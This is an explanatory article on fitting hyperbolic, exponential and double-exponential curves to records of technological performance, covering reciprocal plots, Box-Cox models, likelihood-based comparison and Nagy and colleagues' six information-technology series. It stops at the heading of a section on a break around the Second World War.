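# Hyperbolic growth in technological capability: how the curves are fitted and what they mean

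## What is hyperbolic growth?

Hyperbolic growth is growth that would reach infinity on a definite date if it continued unchanged. A simple example is 100 divided by the number of years left until 2030, which climbs without limit as 2030 approaches. Exponential growth, such as that of money earning a fixed rate of interest, takes the same time for every doubling and stays finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit before the final date.

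In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the world's population, and other researchers have since fitted hyperbolas to economic output and computer performance. The choice of curve matters because the forecast depends on it. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted four kinds of curve to six long records of progress. The curves lay close together over the years with data, but their extrapolations "diverge wildly". Past data may therefore not be enough to choose a curve for forecasting a decade ahead.

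### Measuring how good a technology is

The best-known trend in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, described it in 1965 from a handful of data points. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that computer users care about speed and cost, not the transistor count itself. A performance metric, such as calculations per second per dollar, measures how well a technology does its job. Nagy and colleagues used six: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and the same three capabilities per dollar. Because these metrics don't depend on the type of device, one series can run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

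Most machines on sale in a given year are not the best of their kind, so analysts usually keep only the data points that beat every earlier one. If five computers, in order of date, score 10, 8, 14, 13 and 20, the record series is 10, 14, 20. Nagy and colleagues compare it to a sequence of world records. They use it because historical data are full of gaps, and following only the best performance avoids having to track every technology. A record series also covers more than the life of any one product. A single generation of devices often follows an S-curve, improving fast and then levelling off, and the next generation then takes over the record. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) therefore estimates the long-term rate of improvement from the record-breakers of a whole technological domain, never from one company or one component.

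The growth rate of such a series is its yearly increase as a share of its current size. The doubling time is how long the series would take to double at that rate. It equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate, so a quantity growing steadily at 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

Long records of computing performance span so many powers of ten that, on an ordinary chart, everything before the last few years would lie flat along the bottom. Analysts therefore plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) gives an example in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, and only a few thousand scientists took an interest.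 Ten years later, three doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, although the second affected far more people.

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope is the growth rate. Faster growth bends upward. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, found this upward bend in two thousand years of population estimates and in the estimated output of the world economy.

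### One equation for several kinds of growth

A single equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dy/dt = k·y^r

Here y is the performance metric and dy/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k scales this rate. The feedback exponent r determines how strongly a higher level of y speeds up further growth. Such feedback is plausible in technology, where engineers use existing computers to design new ones, but the equation does not specify what causes the growth.

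When r = 1, doubling y doubles the speed at which it rises, so the growth rate stays at k whatever the size of y. The solution is the exponential y = y₀·e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is always 0.693/k.

With r = 2, doubling y makes it rise four times as fast. The growth rate is now k·y, in proportion to the size already reached. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, calls this a small modification of the exponential equation "with profound consequences". To solve it, divide both sides by y². The left side becomes the rate of change of −1/y and the right side is just k, which means that the reciprocal 1/y falls at a constant rate:

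1/y = 1/y₀ − k·t

Because 1/y falls at a constant rate, it reaches zero at the time t∗ = 1/(k·y₀), when y becomes infinite. Taking the reciprocal gives y = 1/(k·(t∗−t)), the simple hyperbola, whose singularity date is t∗.

The same steps work for every r above 1 and give the general hyperbolic curve:

y = C/(t∗−t)^q, with r = 1 + 1/q

The constant C depends on k and q. When r = 2, q is 1. When r = 3, q is one half, and y grows as one over the square root of the time left. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of self-reinforcing AI research, tabulates such solutions, including r = 1.001, which gives q = 1000. Even that small excess over 1 produces a singularity date, though it may be very far off. When r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. For example, y grows as the square of time when r = ½ and linearly when r = 0. Within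 this family, growth is exponential only when r is exactly 1, which is why economists call it a "knife-edge" case.

### A worked example

Let y = 100/(2030−t), where t is the calendar year. This is the simple hyperbola with k = 0.01. Here y is 2.5 in 1990, 5 in 2010, 10 in 2020 and 20 in 2025, so successive doublings take 20, 10 and 5 years. Each doubling takes half the time left until 2030, so the next would take two and a half years. The infinite series of doubling times, 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, adds up to 40 years, the time from 1990 to 2030.

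An exponential through the first two of those values, 2.5 in 1990 and 5 in 2010, doubles every 20 years forever and reaches only 7.1 in 2020.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2000 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 2010 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2020 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 2025 | 8.4 | 11.7 | 20 |
| 2029 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 100 |

Between 1990 and 2010 the exponential and the hyperbola differ by at most about 6%, which ordinary scatter in the data could easily hide. In 2020 the hyperbola is 41% higher than the exponential, and in 2029 it is ten times as high.

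On an ordinary chart, a hyperbola stays nearly flat for a long time and then shoots up, but the same rule generates both parts. Nielsen, who studies population and economic history, warns against looking for an event that set off the rise. Plotting the reciprocal shows the pattern more clearly. In the example, 1/y is 0.4 in 1990, 0.3 in 2000, 0.2 in 2010 and 0.1 in 2020. These points form a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, with no take-off.

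Nielsen also objects to quoting a doubling time for any growth that is not exponential, because the doubling time changes as the quantity grows. The objection is sound for projections. A projection that kept using a 20-year doubling time measured in 1990 would have fallen steadily further behind the hyperbola after 2010. But successive doubling times are a useful test of whether growth is exponential.

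### Faster than exponential, yet always finite

The middle column of the table shows a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially instead of staying constant. Here the growth rate rises from 2.6% a year in 1990 to 6% in 2020. Other double exponentials would also pass through the two starting points, but this is the simplest. Kurzweil proposed this form for information technology in 2001. A double exponential eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential, but it has a finite value at every date. In 2040, ten years after the hyperbola reaches infinity, the double exponential in the table is about 42.

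Superexponential growth is any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, including both double exponential and hyperbolic growth. They differ in how long they take to reach infinity. Forethought calculates this by adding up the time needed for each small step upward, which is the size of the step divided by the speed of growth at that height. If the speed is k·y^r with r above 1, the later steps go by so quickly that the total time is finite, and the curve has a singularity date. A double exponential follows the equation dy/dt = k·y·log y. Because log y increases more slowly than any positive power of y, this equation lies between the exponential case and every hyperbolic one. Its steps do not speed up enough to make the total time finite, so the curve has no singularity date.

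A shrinking doubling time is therefore weak evidence for a hyperbola. In the essay's example, which could fool a careful observer, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach infinity. Showing that growth is hyperbolic requires showing that the growth rate increases in the right relation to the level already reached, which takes far better data than showing that it increases at all.

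### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down. The example breaks down in 2030 because it requires dividing by zero. For 2031 it gives −100, which is meaningless as a measure of performance. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that don't occur in nature, and take them as a sign of a coming change of regime. Nagy and colleagues argue similarly that a technology that really is on a hyperbola must leave it before t∗, because no machine can perform infinitely well. The singularity date is a property of the fitted equation. It is the latest date the trend could end, but it doesn't show what will end it.

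The "technological singularity" is a different idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the term for the creation of intelligence greater than human, a point beyond which "our models must be discarded". He had first used the word in print ten years earlier, in the magazine *Omni*, according to his list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The 1993 essay cites an even earlier use, in Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann, in which accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge adds that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman intellect.

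Kurzweil, who popularized the term "singularity", uses it in a different sense. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, describes his Singularity as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer has trouble seeing. In his account, the growth leading up to it is smooth and exponential and does not reach infinity.

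Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One was infinite progress in finite time, which few if any writers considered plausible. Sandberg complains that the shared word has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The word can also lead readers to confuse a feature of a fitted curve with the arrival of superhuman AI. A hyperbola fitted to the storage density of magnetic disks has a singularity date, but that date doesn't indicate when machines will outthink people. Superhuman AI could also arrive while growth remains exponential.

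A hyperbola can still be useful before it reaches its impossible end point. Biologists describe the early growth of a population with an exponential, even though they know that food or space will eventually run out. Forethought defends hyperbolic models on the same grounds, and adds that because so much of a hyperbola's growth comes late, a fit that holds for only a short time may still cover a very large range of performance. In the worked example, y rises from 5 to 20 in the fifteen years from 2010 to 2025. If the curve held for four more years, y would reach 100.

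## How is a hyperbola fitted to performance data?

### The reciprocal plot

The quickest way to fit a simple hyperbola is to plot the reciprocal of every data point against time, draw a straight line through the points and read off where it crosses the time axis. This works because the reciprocal of a simple hyperbola falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity date. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, calls this the "method of reciprocal values". It is also a good first check of whether the growth is hyperbolic, because the reciprocal of an exponential flattens out as it falls and never reaches zero, and a sudden take-off would appear as a kink in the line.

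The date read from the plot is sensitive to errors in the data. In the earlier example, y = 100/(2030−t), the line through the 2010 and 2020 points gives the correct date. If someone misreads the 2020 value as 12 instead of 10, which is 20% too high, the reciprocal becomes 0.083 instead of 0.1, and the line reaches zero in about 2027. With a value 20% too low, the date is about 2037. A value 50% too low would equal the 2010 value, so the line would be flat and give no date.

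More data points help, but the reciprocal scale gives the most influence to the oldest figures, which are usually the least reliable. In 1990, when 1/y is 0.4, an error of 10% moves the point by 0.04. In 2020, when 1/y is 0.1, the same percentage error moves it by only 0.01. Least squares, the standard method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the line and the points, so the 1990 error counts 16 times as much.

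The plot also works only when q = 1. If y grows as one over the square of the time left, 1/y follows a curve that levels off as it nears zero, and a straight line through the data gives too early a date.

### Fixing the date first

Taking logarithms of the general hyperbola gives

log y = log C − q·log(t∗−t)

If t∗ is known, this is a straight line with slope −q, and ordinary regression gives C and q. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study of the world economy since prehistory, Roodman (2020) suspects that von Foerster and colleagues, working in 1960 in the age of the slide rule, chose a date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants by least squares.

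When Johansen and Sornette fitted the date and the exponent together, they got many different solutions whose typical errors differed by at most a few percent. So they fixed the date for world population, trying 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn. The later dates fitted recent decades better and the early centuries worse.

In the worked example, the values for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 (2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10) lie exactly on a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. The table gives the best fit to the logarithms of those values for other choices of that date.

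| Chosen singularity date | Best q | Largest gap between curve and data |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.7 | 6% |
| 2030 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2040 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2050 | 2.0 | 7% |
| Never (exponential) | – | 12% |

A curve that ends twenty years too late still passes within 7% of every point, because a larger q makes up for the greater distance. Johansen and Sornette describe the results of fixing the date as reliable and unique. Fixing the date does make the exponent unique, but the data barely constrain the date itself.

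*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language companion to the study, plots world output since 10,000 BCE in three ways. On ordinary axes, the curve looks like a hockey stick. With a logarithmic vertical axis, it still bends well away from the straight line that exponential growth would produce. The third chart also uses a logarithmic horizontal axis that counts back from 2047, a date Roodman took from a separate fit, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before it are equally spaced. The points now lie remarkably close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. This is good evidence of long-run acceleration but poor evidence for 2047 in particular, because axes that count back from neighbouring dates would give lines almost as straight.

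### The Box-Cox family

The reciprocal plot and the ordinary logarithmic chart are both attempts to straighten a curve by transforming y. In 1964 the statisticians George Box and David Cox described a family of transformations that includes both of them. A shape parameter λ selects the transformation:

f(y) = (y^λ − 1)/λ, or log y when λ = 0

With λ = −1, the formula gives 1 − 1/y, which is the reciprocal plot turned upside down. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the logarithm of y, so the family is continuous at λ = 0.

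Nagy and colleagues assume that for some λ the transformed data follow a straight line α + βt. To recover y, set f(y) equal to that line, multiply by λ, add 1 and take the power 1/λ:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

When λ is negative, so is the power, and y becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at

t∗ = −(α + 1/λ)/β

In the running example λ = −1, β = 0.01 and α = −19.3, which gives 20.3/0.01 = 2030.

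Differentiating y shows how the family relates to the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^r. The result is dy/dt = β·y^(1−λ), so k = β and r = 1 − λ. The exponent q of the hyperbola is −1/λ. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, and dividing ln 2 by the growth rate gives the doubling time:

doubling time = (ln 2/β)·(1 + λ(α + βt))

This is a straight line in t with slope λ·ln 2, and for a hyperbola it hits zero at the singularity date. In the example the doubling time is 13.9 years in 2010 and 6.9 years in 2020. (The actual doubling from 2010 takes only ten years, because growth speeds up on the way.)

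| λ | Shape of the curve | r | Change in doubling time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight line | 0 | +8.3 months |
| ½ | square of time | ½ | +4.2 months |
| 0 | exponential | 1 | none |
| −½ | one over the square of the time left | 1½ | −4.2 months |
| −1 | simple hyperbola | 2 | −8.3 months |
| −2 | one over the square root of the time left | 3 | −16.6 months |

The usual next step would be to transform the data with the best λ and run a straight-line regression on the new scale. Nagy and colleagues instead leave the data on the logarithmic scale and fit a curve to them there:

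log y(t) = (1/λ)·log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

Here ε(t) is the error, the gap between the data and the trend. A computer estimates α, β and λ together, so the analyst doesn't have to guess a singularity date in advance. To test whether growth is exponential, the analyst checks whether λ could be zero.

### Raw errors or logarithmic errors

The error is the difference between the data and the curve on the raw scale, but it depends on their ratio on the logarithmic scale. If every value in the example is uncertain by 10%, the raw error is 0.25 in 1990 and 1 in 2020, so after squaring, the 2020 error counts 16 times as much. The reciprocal plot has the reverse effect, giving the 1990 error 16 times the weight. For a record that spans many powers of ten, a raw-scale fit depends almost entirely on the last few machines. Measurement errors in such records tend to be proportional to the values measured,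 so the logarithmic scale is the natural choice.

Competing curves need to be fitted on the same scale. If an analyst fits an exponential to the logarithms of the data and a hyperbola to the raw values, then compares their errors on the raw scale, the hyperbola has an unfair advantage because only it was fitted to minimize those errors. An early hyperbolic fit to AI capability data from the evaluation group METR had this flaw, and comparing the curves on the same terms reversed the result.

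Taking logarithms can also change which curve is being fitted. For world output and share prices, Johansen and Sornette fitted a hyperbola to the logarithm of the data, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. A quantity whose logarithm follows a hyperbola grows much faster near the singularity than one that follows a hyperbola itself. So their output and population charts look alike but show fits to different equations.

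### Errors that come in runs

Ordinary regression assumes that each error is independent of the others. When Nagy and colleagues examined straight-line fits to the logarithms of their six records, this assumption failed, and so did the straight line. That isn't surprising. A machine far ahead of the trend can hold the record for years, and its successors often inherit its design. They therefore allowed errors at two times t and t′ to be correlated:

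Cov(ε(t), ε(t′)) = σ²·exp(−|t−t′|/ρ)

The variance σ² sets the size of the errors and ρ sets how long a deviation lasts. If ρ were ten years, the correlation would be 0.82 between errors two years apart and 0.14 between errors twenty years apart. Nagy and colleagues tried three other formulas and kept this one because it fitted best.

Ignoring the correlation makes a result look more certain than it is, because ten machines from one good year are not ten independent pieces of evidence. It can also mislead about the curve's shape, because a run of good years at the end of a record bends the data upward, as a hyperbola would.

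Roodman has a deeper objection to adding errors onto a smooth curve. Where growth feeds on itself, a shock does more than displace one data point. If a plague cuts output, all later growth starts from a smaller base. Roodman's own model puts a random shock into every instant of growth. Informally,

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where s scales the feedback, δ is a steady rate of decay or growth, and B corresponds to −λ. To test the method, Roodman simulated many histories from this model, sampled each one at 36 dates spaced like the real data, and estimated B in two ways. An older method, which adds independent errors to each period's growth, gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.136. For the new method it was 0.05. The test favours the new method, because the simulated data came from the very model it assumes, and Roodman concedes that theory guaranteed the outcome. The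 size of the difference is still informative, since a careless treatment of errors made the estimate almost three times as scattered.

Even this model's errors on the real data fall in the same direction several dates in a row. When Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier observations, world output was surprisingly high compared with the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then surprisingly low at four consecutive dates from 1990 on.

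### Which data points go in

A record series keeps any overestimate that beats the current record, and that figure may then exclude accurate ones that come later. If a laboratory overstates the speed of an ordinary machine, the figure may still fall below the record and be left out. The five computers in the first section scored 10, 8, 14, 13 and 20. If the third score were wrongly given as 21, the record series would be 10, 21, and the genuine 20 would be left out. An overstated point near the end distorts the fit most. The misread value of 12, for example, moved the date from 2030 to 2027.

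The starting year and the spacing of the data also affect the projected date. Roodman ran the same model on several versions of the world output series. With estimates going back to one million BCE and yearly figures after 1950, the median date at which simulated output became infinite was 2060. Keeping only about one figure per decade after 1950 moved it to 2041. Dropping everything before 10,000 BCE as well gave 2047. The yearly figures probably delay the date because they contain booms and slumps that soon reverse, which cause a model of long-run growth to underestimate the feedback. Roodman mildly prefers the 2047 version, partly because human society before language may have followed different rules.

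Two reasonable decisions about which data to include shifted the date by up to 19 years, with no change to the equation. The accuracy of the ancient figures mattered less. When Roodman multiplied or divided the earliest values by about 2.7, and adjusted later ones by less, the date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

### An added constant

Some analysts add a constant to the hyperbola:

y = A + C/(t∗−t)^q

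Johansen and Sornette use the constant A to absorb the effect of the starting level, which matters most far from the singularity. When they fitted world population from year 0 to 1998, A was near zero, q was about 1.9, and the singularity fell in 2078, 28 years after the latest date they had tried by hand.

Including a constant in the hyperbola can produce a singularity date from exponential data. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year is 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The curve 12/(4−t) − 2 passes through all three values but becomes infinite in year 4, when the exponential has only reached 16. Without the constant, a hyperbola could match those values only in the limit where its singularity date goes to infinity and it becomes the exponential.

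### Comparing rival curves

A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, so you can't tell which curve is right from closeness of fit. Statisticians start from the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data would be if the fitted curve and its error model were true. They usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood.

A likelihood ratio test can compare two curves when one is a special case of the other. The exponential is the Box-Cox curve with λ fixed at zero, so the test applies to them. The test statistic is twice the difference in log likelihood between the two fitted curves. If growth were exponential, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a larger value is evidence against the exponential. Nagy and colleagues also used this test to compare the exponential with a piecewise exponential, which has two exponential stretches that join at a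 break date. The usual thresholds are somewhat too lenient for this comparison, because the fitting procedure tries many break dates and keeps the best one, which makes an apparent break more likely to arise by chance.

A hyperbola is not a special case of a double exponential, nor the other way round, so for such pairs analysts use information criteria:

AIC = 2p − 2·log L

BIC = p·ln n − 2·log L

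Here L is the likelihood, p is the number of fitted parameters, and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 for each parameter, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ln n, which exceeds 2 when there are at least eight data points.

In the models of Nagy and colleagues, the exponential has four parameters: α, β and two that describe the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the piecewise exponential has six. With 30 data points, ln n is 3.4, so the hyperbola must raise the log likelihood by more than 1.7 over the exponential to get a better BIC, but only by more than 1 to get a better AIC. If it raises the log likelihood by 1.3, the hyperbola has the better AIC and the exponential has the better BIC.

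A small difference in BIC is weak evidence for one curve over another. If two curves seemed equally plausible beforehand, a difference of 2 corresponds to odds of less than 3 to 1 in favor of the one with the better score. BIC scores are comparable only when every curve is fitted to the same data points on the same scale.

A criterion can only rank the curves that the analyst includes. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) studied more than 120 infantry weapons, from the longbow to the assault rifle. They compared an exponential with four superexponential curves and found a superexponential trend. The four were a double exponential, a piecewise exponential with a break in 1832, and two curves in which the logarithm of performance rises as the square or the cube of time. None of them has a singularity date. The result is evidence of acceleration over eight centuries,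 but it doesn't test whether the acceleration was hyperbolic.

Both criteria are calculated from the same data used to fit the curve, so an out-of-sample test is needed to determine whether the best-scoring curve can forecast.

### An interval for the singularity date

A fit usually comes with a single best date, which may be only slightly better than dates far away. Profile likelihood shows how much better. Choose a candidate date, fit all the other parameters as well as possible with that date held fixed, and note the likelihood. Then repeat for the next candidate. The table of dates from 2025 to 2050 was the first step of such a profile. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a size that the fit also has to estimate, the profile has a simple form:

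L(t∗) ∝ SSE(t∗)^(−n/2)

SSE is the sum of squared errors of the best-fitting curve with that date. A 95% interval contains all dates whose likelihood is at least about 15% of the maximum, which is equivalent to the threshold of 3.84.

In *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast of the Burst*, Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) applied the method to financial bubbles, using a model in which prices accelerate towards a critical time. One of their cases was the Shanghai stock index, with data up to 12 June 2015, the day it peaked. The best-fitting critical time was in early July, but 18 June fitted almost as well, with a sum of squared errors only about 1% larger and a likelihood 64% of the maximum. They conclude that a single best date can be "quite misleading". They add that an ordinary profile likelihood understates the uncertainty, because at each candidate date it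 treats the other parameters as known exactly. Their modified version includes a correction for this.

The four points in the worked example lie exactly on the curve, so calculating such an interval for them requires assuming a size for the errors. If typical errors are 5%, the 95% interval runs from about 2024 to 2049, which is from six years before the true date to nineteen years after it. If typical errors are 11%, the interval starts in 2021 and has no upper end, because even the exponential fits well enough.

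The interval is lopsided because the data limit how early the date can be more tightly than how late it can be. A curve that has to pass through the 2020 value cannot become infinite before 2020, and as its date approaches the last data point, it turns up so steeply that it soon misses the data. Moving the date later changes the curve less and less. Suppose the doubling time is now 7 years and is shrinking by 0.7 years per year, so that it will reach zero in 10 years. If the true rate of shrinkage is 50% higher, the date is 6.7 years away. If it is 50% lower, the date is 20 years away, and if the doubling time isn't shrinking at all, there is no date. Symmetrical uncertainty about the rate therefore produces asymmetrical uncertainty about the date, which a symmetrical margin, such as the ±16 years that Roodman gives for 2047, does not show.

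### When the data do not bend

If growth is close to exponential, the best-fitting λ is close to zero. As λ approaches zero, the term 1/λ in the formula for t∗ pushes the singularity date toward infinity. Software that searches only up to some final year will then return that year, or one near it, as the best date. This date can be mistaken for a finding, but it only reflects the search limit the analyst set.

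A half-joking blog post from February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted simple hyperbolas with an added constant to five measures of AI progress, including test scores, the amount of text a dollar buys and the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. With the constant, a hyperbola approaches a straight line as its singularity date moves later. For four of the five series, the fit kept improving as the date moved later, so there was no best date. Only the count of papers had a finite best date, in 2034. Removing that series moved the combined date to the edge of the search range.

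A peak at a finite date shows only that a hyperbola fits the count of papers better than a straight line does. The post takes the date as a sign that the count is truly hyperbolic, but a hyperbola with an added constant can also give a finite date when fitted to exponential growth, as the values 1, 2 and 4 showed. The paper count would therefore need to be compared with an exponential too.

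## Did information technology improve hyperbolically up to the early 2000s?

From the nineteenth century to 2004, information technology improved faster than exponentially. A hyperbola fits the record well, but so do a double exponential and two exponentials joined at a break date, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. The main evidence comes from Nagy and colleagues, who reanalysed six series that earlier researchers had interpreted as exponential.

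### The six records

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the data in 2006. Their storage series runs from punch cards to magnetic and optical disks, and their bandwidth series runs from single cables through coaxial cable to optical fibre. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) compares the results with eight new series for energy technology. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

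| Performance metric | Period | Growth per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8 ± 1.6% | 0.92 |
| Storage per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2 ± 3.1% | 0.94 |
| Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 18.9 ± 2.7% | 0.88 |
| Bandwidth per km of cable per dollar | 1850–2004 | 19.1 ± 2.8% | 0.88 |
| Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8 ± 2.7% | 0.94 |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9 ± 2.5% | 0.95 |

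At these rates, calculations per second doubled about every two years and bandwidth about every four.

Koh and Magee had reason to expect constant rates. Engineers build each improvement on everything they already know, so the next step should be proportional to the level already reached, which is the growth equation with r = 1. Magee's workshop slides, *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (2008), list more than 40 long-term cases of exponential progress, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) cites an extension of this work to 73 metrics in 28 fields of technology, and still gives each field a single rate of improvement.

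But these comparisons tested the exponential only against slower-growing curves. For energy technology, Koh and Magee compared it with a straight line. Magee's slides compare it with an S-shaped logistic curve. Fitted to Moore's original data, the logistic curve levels off below 10,000, and chips had since reached about a billion. Both comparisons are good evidence that progress did not level off, but neither could detect whether it grew faster than exponentially.

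The high R² values don't rule out hyperbolic growth either. R² here is the share of the variation in the logarithms of the data that the fitted line accounts for. In the worked example, the values 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 lie exactly on a hyperbola, yet a straight line through their logarithms has an R² of 0.96, which is higher than any in the table.

### Two assumptions that failed

Koh and Magee's regression assumes that the logarithm of performance follows a straight line and that the errors are independent, keep the same typical size, and follow a normal distribution. Nagy and colleagues found that the straight-line and independence assumptions failed in all six series.

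When a straight line is fitted to an upward-bending curve, the data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. In the worked example, the first and last values are about 10% and 12% above the line, and the two between them are 7% and 12% below. A lucky run of good years can produce a similar pattern, so an analyst who rules out only the straight line may mistake luck for acceleration.

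Nagy and colleagues kept the other two assumptions but dropped both of these together, replacing the straight line with the Box-Cox curve and allowing for correlated errors. Allowing for correlation usually widens the interval around the shape parameter λ, which makes the exponential harder to reject. They also left out one machine, a 2001 Alpha Server, after Magee confirmed that its published figures were wrong.

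### Acceleration in every series

The best-fitting λ was negative in all six cases, and each 95% interval excluded zero. Doubling times therefore shrank over every record, and each fitted curve is a hyperbola with a singularity date. Nagy and colleagues calculated these dates but concluded that the uncertainties were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

Rejecting a constant rate in all six series is strong evidence against it, though weaker than six independent results would be. Three of the series measure storage, bandwidth and calculation, and the other three measure the same capabilities per dollar, so a breakthrough such as the integrated circuit raises both the speed of computers and the speed that a dollar buys.

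A negative λ also doesn't establish that the growth was hyperbolic. Suppose a technology improved at one constant rate until 1945 and at a faster constant rate afterwards. Its record would bend upward once on a logarithmic chart, and a Box-Cox curve can bend upward on such a chart only if λ is negative. The fit would then give a singularity date even though the technology was not heading towards a singularity. Nagy and colleagues therefore had to compare the hyperbola with other accelerating curves to find out whether it was the right shape.

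### Three curves that fit about equally well

Their piecewise exponential has two straight stretches on the logarithmic scale:

log y = α + βt up to the break date τ

log y = α + βt + γ(t−τ) after it

The growth rate is β before the break and β + γ after it. The double exponential is

log y = ζ + e^(η+θt)

Its growth rate is θ·e^(η+θt), which grows at the constant rate θ. The constants ζ and η set the starting level and the starting growth rate.

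Using a likelihood ratio test, Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential in favour of the piecewise exponential for all six metrics. They then ranked the curves by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola for every metric except bandwidth without the cost adjustment. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola for four of the six. Most of the differences were small, and Nagy and colleagues declined to choose among the three curves.

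The comparison between the hyperbola and the double exponential is the easier one to interpret. Both curves have five parameters, so the penalty cancels and the score depends only on how well each curve fits. *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011), an extended abstract written for a more general debate, describes the hyperbola as the better fit "more often than not". That is correct, but the count is four series to two and the comparison is very close. If the two curves were equally good and each series were a fair coin toss, the hyperbola would win at least four of the six about a third of the time.

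The piecewise exponential leads on BIC even after the penalty for its sixth parameter. But searching for the best break date inflates that lead, just as it makes the likelihood ratio test too lenient.

The worked example shows why such curves are hard to tell apart. A piecewise exponential that doubles every 20 years from 1990 to 2010, and every 10 years after that, equals the hyperbola in 1990, 2010 and 2020 and stays within about 6% of it between those dates. By 2029, however, the piecewise exponential has reached only 19, while the hyperbola has reached 100.

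### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil's mathematical argument for the double exponential is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It uses three quantities: W is the world's knowledge, V is the speed of computation, and N is the resources that people devote to computation. The speed of computation is proportional to knowledge, and resources grow exponentially:

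V = c₁W

N = c₃·e^(c₄t)

Knowledge grows in proportion to the product of the two:

dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

Dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially because the resources do. W therefore grows as a double exponential, and so does V, which is proportional to W.

The result depends on how resources grow. If they stay constant, the last equation reduces to dW/dt = k·W, and growth is exponential. If they grow in proportion to knowledge, it becomes dW/dt = k·W², the equation of the simple hyperbola. Kurzweil's version falls between these cases, with spending on computing rising at a steady rate regardless of how fast the technology improves. Forethought likewise considers a double exponential plausible when the two factors that drive growth have different sources.

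Kurzweil's model also implies that the constant θ in the fitted curve should equal c₄, the growth rate of the resources devoted to computing. If the two differed greatly, the curve might still fit, but Kurzweil's explanation of it would be wrong. The two could be compared, but Nagy and colleagues tested only the curve.

Kurzweil's appendix also contains equations with hyperbolic solutions, which he set aside because finite matter and energy can't yield infinite knowledge. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales object that a hyperbolic trend need not last until its singularity date. Finite resources would also rule out a double exponential, which outgrows any fixed limit too, though later.

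Some popular evidence for acceleration doesn't distinguish between these curves. A talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) contrasts the ninety years it took to reach the first million instructions per second per thousand dollars with the single day it took, at the time of the talk, to add another million. Ordinary exponential growth can produce the same contrast. A quantity that doubles every year adds one unit a day once it passes about 530, with no change in its growth rate.

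### A break around the Second World War

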